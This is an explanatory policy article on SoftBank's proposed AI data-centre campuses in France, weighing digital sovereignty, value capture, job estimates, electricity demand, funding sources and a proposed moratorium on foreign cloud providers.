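A foreign company that owns a data centre doesn't necessarily have access to the data in it. One data-centre operator told the inquiry that it supplied only the building and had no access to its clients' data, according to the Assemblée nationale's record of the hearing. SoftBank would be in the same position if it leased its French sites to companies with their own servers. But it would still choose the tenants, and so would largely decide who gets the computing power at a 1 GW campus.

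For the data itself, the nationality of a data centre's tenant matters more than that of its owner. American companies must answer demands from US federal authorities even for data they store in France, as Green MP Cyrielle Chatelain, rapporteur of a parliamentary inquiry, explains in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026). An American cloud company renting a building in Picardy would be subject to the same US demands whether the owner was Japanese or French.

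American companies can also cut people off from digital services. They did this to Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, after the US government sanctioned him, and he also lost payment services. The US government's temporary ban on foreign users in June came just as Anthropic was about to share one of its most advanced models with 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

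The government replies that France gains some control by having the machines on its territory. In SoftBank Group's announcement, the economy minister, Roland Lescure, said the investment "contributes to our goal of digital sovereignty". Chatelain partly agrees. She writes that location is necessary but not sufficient for control over data, and that it may be the only way to keep some control if AI becomes vital infrastructure.

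This reply is right about the buildings, because France can inspect a data centre on its soil, tax it and regulate its use of power and water. But France can't force a foreign supplier to provide software updates or access to a model.

French ownership would not solve the problem by itself, because a French data-centre owner would seek tenants in much the same market, where French customers also choose American services. Among French people who use AI tools, 79% use ChatGPT and 14% use Mistral's Le Chat, according to survey figures in Chatelain's report. The operator at the hearing said that public bodies provided just under 2% of its revenue. Clients with SecNumCloud certification, the French security standard for cloud services, provided less than 5% of its revenue in France.

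Julien Nocetti, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, defined digital sovereignty for Kloetzli in more practical terms, as managing the dependencies a country considers most critical or least acceptable without trying to do everything alone. By that standard, France needs enough computing capacity under European control to run the services it could not do without. Mistral has made a start by reserving up to 200 MW from Campus AI, about 1% of the capacity that data-centre projects have reserved in France.

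Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the inquiry that Europe would otherwise have to import models and accept the choices and biases of American and Chinese developers. His company shows that foreign capital can coexist with some European control. Mistral will rent its space from a company that is 70% Emirati and fill it with American chips, but it will decide which models run there.

### Where the money would go

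The critics' argument about value is easiest to test on the first phase of SoftBank's project, using the estimates of its cost with chips installed.

| Spending | Estimated amount | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing hardware | €58 billion | Nvidia and other foreign suppliers |
| Buildings, electrical equipment and cooling | €45 billion | Contractors and equipment makers, partly French |
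| Electricity | €1.9 billion a year at full load | EDF or other power suppliers |
| Profit from selling computing | unknown | The company that runs the servers |

France loses most clearly on hardware. Chatelain writes that operators currently buy all their AI chips from Nvidia, with almost no value added in France. If SoftBank's tenants do the same, more than half of the €103 billion needed to build and fill the sites would go abroad.

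Electricity sales bring in less than the size of the sites suggests. Mensch told the inquiry that electricity makes up about 10% of the total cost of producing AI output. For SoftBank's first phase, the share is about 12%, excluding staff and interest costs, if the chips last five years and the buildings 20.

Chatelain considers the sale of computing the most valuable part of the business, and she compares three arrangements:

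- If an American cloud company serves French customers from abroad, France gets none of the value.
- If the same company uses a data centre in France, the country gains the construction work, the operating jobs and the electricity sales, but most of the value still leaves the EU.
- Most of the value stays in the EU only if a European company provides the service with its own or open models, and with at least some European funding.

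By this reasoning, SoftBank's sites are better for France than data centres abroad, but how much better depends on the tenants, whom SoftBank has not named. The experience of the American operator Digital Realty suggests that many will be foreign. Its French head, Fabrice Coquio, told the inquiry that about half of its clients in France were from outside Europe, as in every other European country where it operates.

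The fund manager's nationality also affects where the fees go. Managers typically charge 2% of the money invested each year and keep 20% of the profits. Fees on the campus that Verne and Ardian plan near Paris would go to Ardian, a Paris firm, even if the fund's investors were foreign, while Brookfield's fees would go to a Canadian firm.

Lescure also replied that French suppliers gain, naming Schneider Electric and EDF. Schneider does benefit, but SoftBank has not published the value of its orders, and Schneider could sell equipment to the same customers if they built in Germany or Spain. The benefit that depends on building in France is the planned factory cluster in Dunkirk, with 350 jobs.

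The tax benefits of data centres are clearer for local government than for the national budget. The Sénat has described the local tax revenue from data centres as significant, and at Fouju it could be several times the village's current budget. Corporation tax revenue is less certain because it depends on how an international company divides its taxable profit between countries.

Two American economists, Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, have modelled the wider risk in a paper that Chatelain cites. In their model, a foreign AI supplier with enough market power can keep the savings from automation, so prices in the importing country don't fall and displaced workers may struggle to find jobs in other sectors. The model assumes that AI replaces workers and gives no estimate for France.

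The economists propose strengthening the importing country's bargaining position, and they note that open models can limit what suppliers charge. Local data centres could help if French companies can rent space in them to run open models, but they would help much less if one American company took a whole campus.

### How many jobs each billion euros would bring

SoftBank's €45 billion investment would create 900 operating jobs, which looks very few beside the 15,600 jobs the government promised for the whole €93 billion. The comparison is fair only if the 15,600 excludes the 8,600 jobs in building SoftBank's data centres.

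The government's job total for all 71 projects probably excludes SoftBank's 8,600 construction jobs. Six pledges account for about 7,800 jobs without them: 1,250 at SoftBank's data centres and factories, 3,000 at Amazon, 2,400 at Data4, 700 at Campus AI's second site, 330 at Verne and 120 at Nebius. Adding the construction jobs would bring these six to about 16,400, more than the government's total. Officials could have included them only by leaving out other jobs, such as Data4's, which Business France calls indirect.

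| Jobs counted | Jobs | € billion | Jobs per € billion | € million per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, data-centre operations | 900 | 45 | 20 | 50 |
| SoftBank, with the factory cluster | 1,250 | 45 | 28 | 36 |
| SoftBank, with construction as well | 9,850 | 45 | 219 | 4.6 |
| Whole summit | 15,600 | 93 | 168 | 6.0 |
| Other 70 projects, if the total excludes SoftBank's construction jobs | 14,350 | 48 | 299 | 3.3 |
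| Other 70 projects, if the total includes them | 5,750 | 48 | 120 | 8.3 |

If the summit's job total excludes construction jobs, the other projects would create about 11 times as many jobs per euro as SoftBank. If the total includes them, the other projects would still create about four times as many jobs per euro as SoftBank would in permanent jobs. SoftBank would create more jobs per euro than the other projects only if the total includes its temporary construction jobs, which is unlikely.

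SoftBank's estimate is at least realistic. Chatelain reports that Yoann Ferron, a recruitment specialist at the staffing company Randstad, expects a 100 MW data centre to create about 30 operating jobs. At that rate, SoftBank's 3.1 GW would need about 930 people. Verne's campus would need about 150, less than half of what the company promises.

Some of the difference between companies may come from whether they count contractors. Amazon's cloud business told the inquiry that every 1,000 square metres of data centre supports about 2.5 jobs for its own staff and 4.8 for contractors. An investor that counts both groups can promise nearly three times as many jobs as one that counts only its own staff.

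Supporters of data centres often cite a much larger number. The Sénat credits the industry with about 50,000 direct and indirect jobs, close to the 48,400 in EY-Parthenon's *Etude d’impact économique, social et environnemental de la filière des datacenters* (2025). About 30,000 of those are direct jobs, including work for contractors. But France had only 714 MW of installed capacity in 2024, according to the industry lobby France Datacenter's *Plaidoyer pour un numérique utile, responsable et ancré dans les territoires* (2026). If jobs grew in proportion to capacity, SoftBank's first phase would create about 130,000 direct jobs. SoftBank expects fewer than 10,000, even including construction, so the existing industry is a poor guide to employment at the new campuses.

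### Whether France has a better use for the electricity

Mensch also warned the Sénat that giving much of France's cheap nuclear power to foreign companies' data centres could leave European AI companies short of it, according to Dogfinance's *Choose France 2026* (2026), an unsigned article on a finance website. His own cost estimate suggests that the price of power is a minor problem for Mistral. If electricity is 10% of total costs, a 20% discount cuts a competitor's total costs by only about 2%. Losing a grid connection to a foreign company would hurt Mistral much more.

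Mistral's deal with Microsoft also makes the distinction Mensch draws less clear, because an American company will benefit from some of the electricity Mistral has secured.

The most detailed case for keeping the power for other uses is The Shift Project's *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France*, published on 26 November 2026. Its high forecast, which is far above other estimates, assumes that developers complete a large share of the projects that already have a right to connect to RTE's grid.

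| Data centres in France | Year | TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Official count of use | 2024 | 4.3 |
| RTE's estimate of use | early 2020s | 10 |
| RTE's forecast | 2030 | 12–20 |
| RTE's forecast | 2035 | 19–28 |
| The Shift Project's high forecast | 2035 | 80 |
| The Shift Project's high forecast | 2050 | about 120 |

The official count comes from *La consommation d’électricité des data centers en 2024* (2026) by SDES, the ecology ministry's statistics service. It covers 471 data centres that each used more than 1 gigawatt-hour, so RTE's 10 TWh probably also includes small server rooms. RTE's figures appear in a study of AI and energy by the competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence (2025). Breizh-Info gives The Shift Project's 2050 forecast as 117 TWh, which the think tank rounds to 120.

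The 2050 forecast of 120 TWh a year equals an average draw of 13.7 GW, or 65% of the 21 GW reserved. Meeting it would require developers to build nearly all of the reserved capacity, or others to replace those that drop out. Phantom projects make this unlikely in the near term, but 24 years is long enough for new developers to take over many of the connections.

RTE's forecast for 2035 looks too low if just the leading projects go ahead. SoftBank's first phase and Fouju would together use 24 TWh a year at 60% load, and existing data centres would add at least 4 TWh, enough to reach the top of RTE's range.

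The industry expects much less AI capacity by 2030 than Macron does. France Datacenter forecasts about 2.3 GW of installed capacity nationwide by then, with 35% to 40% of it for AI. That is under 1 GW for AI, while Macron expects SoftBank alone to have 3.1 GW in full production that year.

The Shift Project expects only limited conflict over electricity in 2035, unless renewable power grows more slowly than planned. But the 80 TWh it projects for data centres that year is twice what all electrified transport in France would use, and four times what hydrogen production would use. At full load, SoftBank's first phase would use 27 TWh a year, more than hydrogen production.

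If demand followed the high forecast, France would be short of electricity by 2050 unless it greatly expanded nuclear or renewable power. That demand would equal 27% of the 440 TWh that France uses today, according to slides The Shift Project presented in March. It would also be three times the limit of about 40 TWh that the group's earlier report, *Intelligence artificielle, données, calculs*, described as compatible with carbon neutrality.

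Macron and Son reply that France already exports its surplus electricity, so data centres would use power that now goes abroad. The Shift Project answers that those exports earn money and reduce emissions in other countries. Data centres are therefore a better use of the surplus only if they pay more than foreign buyers would or bring enough other benefits.

The claim that foreign data centres will take French industry's electricity is therefore weak at the national level for the next decade. Chatelain's report also finds enough electricity overall, but warns of local conflicts where the grid is congested. The claim becomes stronger after 2035, as the rest of the economy switches to electricity.

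The Shift Project also warns that operators might turn to gas. It writes that no French project has publicly announced such a plan, though Nebius may rely on gas temporarily at Béthune.

Environmental groups use larger comparisons, which need to be read with some care. Data for Good, an association of technology workers, estimates that a planned 400 MW data centre at Gauriaguet, near Bordeaux, would use as much electricity as 730,000 households and as much water as 209,000 people (Loupia, 2026, *Un seul data center girondin pèserait 92 % de la puissance du Sud-Ouest*).

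The electricity figure is about 4,800 kilowatt-hours per household if the site runs at full load all year, so it is probably a maximum. The water figure is harder to assess. Data4 expects its larger campus at Escaudain to use only as much water as 40 flats do. Different cooling systems could explain much of the gap, and Data for Good may also have included water that power stations use.

### Why French investors don't pay for more of it

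The government's most basic reply is that France and Europe lack computing capacity. Batiactu's *Vers un changement d'échelle pour les data centers ?* (2026) reports that France has more than 350 data centres, which the government considers too few to secure the country's digital sovereignty. The Shift Project supports part of this case, estimating that data centres abroad account for 60% of the electricity behind French digital use.

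But moving all of that computing to France would take much less power than the pledges imply. If data centres in France use 4.3 to 10 TWh a year and meet 40% of French users' needs, the other 60% would take about 6 to 15 TWh. Even the higher figure is slightly less than SoftBank's first phase would use at 60% load. French demand for AI will grow, but projects totalling 21 GW also need many foreign customers.

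This is consistent with Macron's pitch, since he said the projects would make France "by far the leading country hosting data centres" in Europe, and Son talked openly about exporting computing. But it weakens the argument that France needs all of these data centres for its own independence. The Shift Project likewise writes that hosting more data centres does not guarantee greater digital sovereignty.

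A related reply is that foreigners have to fund these projects because too little French savings is invested in them. Chatelain's report calls Europe's shortage of investment capital a recurring finding. Yet the November summit and the bank loan for Mistral's chips show that French money is available for industry, and some for computing projects with a clear customer, but few French investors have chosen to own very large data centres.

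A German project shows that domestic money can pay for a large site when the owner needs computing itself. In November 2025 the Schwarz Group, which owns the Lidl supermarkets, announced an €11 billion data centre at Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin. The group's cloud business serves its own shops and sells services to other companies. But Germany also relies on American investors. Google announced €5.5 billion of spending there in the same month, mostly on data centres and offices.

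Dependence on American operators is common across Europe. Kloetzli cites a European Commission report forecasting that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will run 65% of the continent's data centres by 2028. France is unusual mainly in how much of its new capacity depends on investors from Japan, Canada and the Emirates, who would usually need those operators, or similar companies, as tenants.

The French state could create more demand for local suppliers through its own purchases. Chatelain estimates that public bodies spend €1.5 billion a year on software from outside Europe and could already replace €1 billion of it. She argues in *Les conclusions de 6 mois d'enquête sur nos vulnérabilités numériques*, a statement on her website, that effective, free and sovereign alternatives exist. That is plausible for much office software, but according to her own report, Europe has no access to the most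 advanced AI models. European procurement rules also stop public bodies from favouring a bidder just because it is French.

### The proposed moratorium and the 2027 election

According to Musset (2026), writing for the telecoms site Univers Freebox, the inquiry made 18 recommendations, including an immediate moratorium on new data centres for the American cloud giants. Batiactu's *Un moratoire sur les data centers étrangers préconisé par les députés* (2026) described tighter control of foreign data centres as gaining support across party lines.

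A ban based on who uses a data centre fits the argument about control better than one based on who owns it. Under a ban on certain users, SoftBank could still build at Le Bosquel, but it could not lease the campus to Microsoft or Amazon. These companies are among the tenants lenders trust most, so losing them could stop the project almost as effectively as a refused permit.

The government has not accepted that France should wait. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, has made digital sovereignty her guiding principle, but argues that France can't stop AI and has to master it.

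Politicians preparing for the 2027 presidential election use similar language for different policies:

- **Jean-Luc Mélenchon**, on the radical left, wants "digital decolonisation" from the United States. Others on the left have proposed a moratorium on "non-sovereign" data centres, a term that could cover most of the June pledges.
- **François Ruffin**, also on the left, has concentrated on the cost to the public, attacking what he calls preferential electricity rates for data centres.
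- **Édouard Philippe**, a centre-right former prime minister, warns that France and the EU risk becoming digital vassals, and wants to invest heavily in AI.
- **Jordan Bardella**, president of the National Rally, calls AI a major issue of national sovereignty. His party has supported faster data-centre construction.

The traditional right is worried too. Christophe Gomart, a member of the European Parliament for Les Républicains, called Europe a "digital colony" of the United States in a debate on data centres that Public Sénat published on 5 December.

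Philippe and Bardella could accept SoftBank's data centres and still demand more French control over them, for example by reserving some capacity for European companies. Mélenchon's position leaves less room for compromise if the tenants are American. SoftBank may have to negotiate its first leases before it knows which of these policies the next president will adopt.
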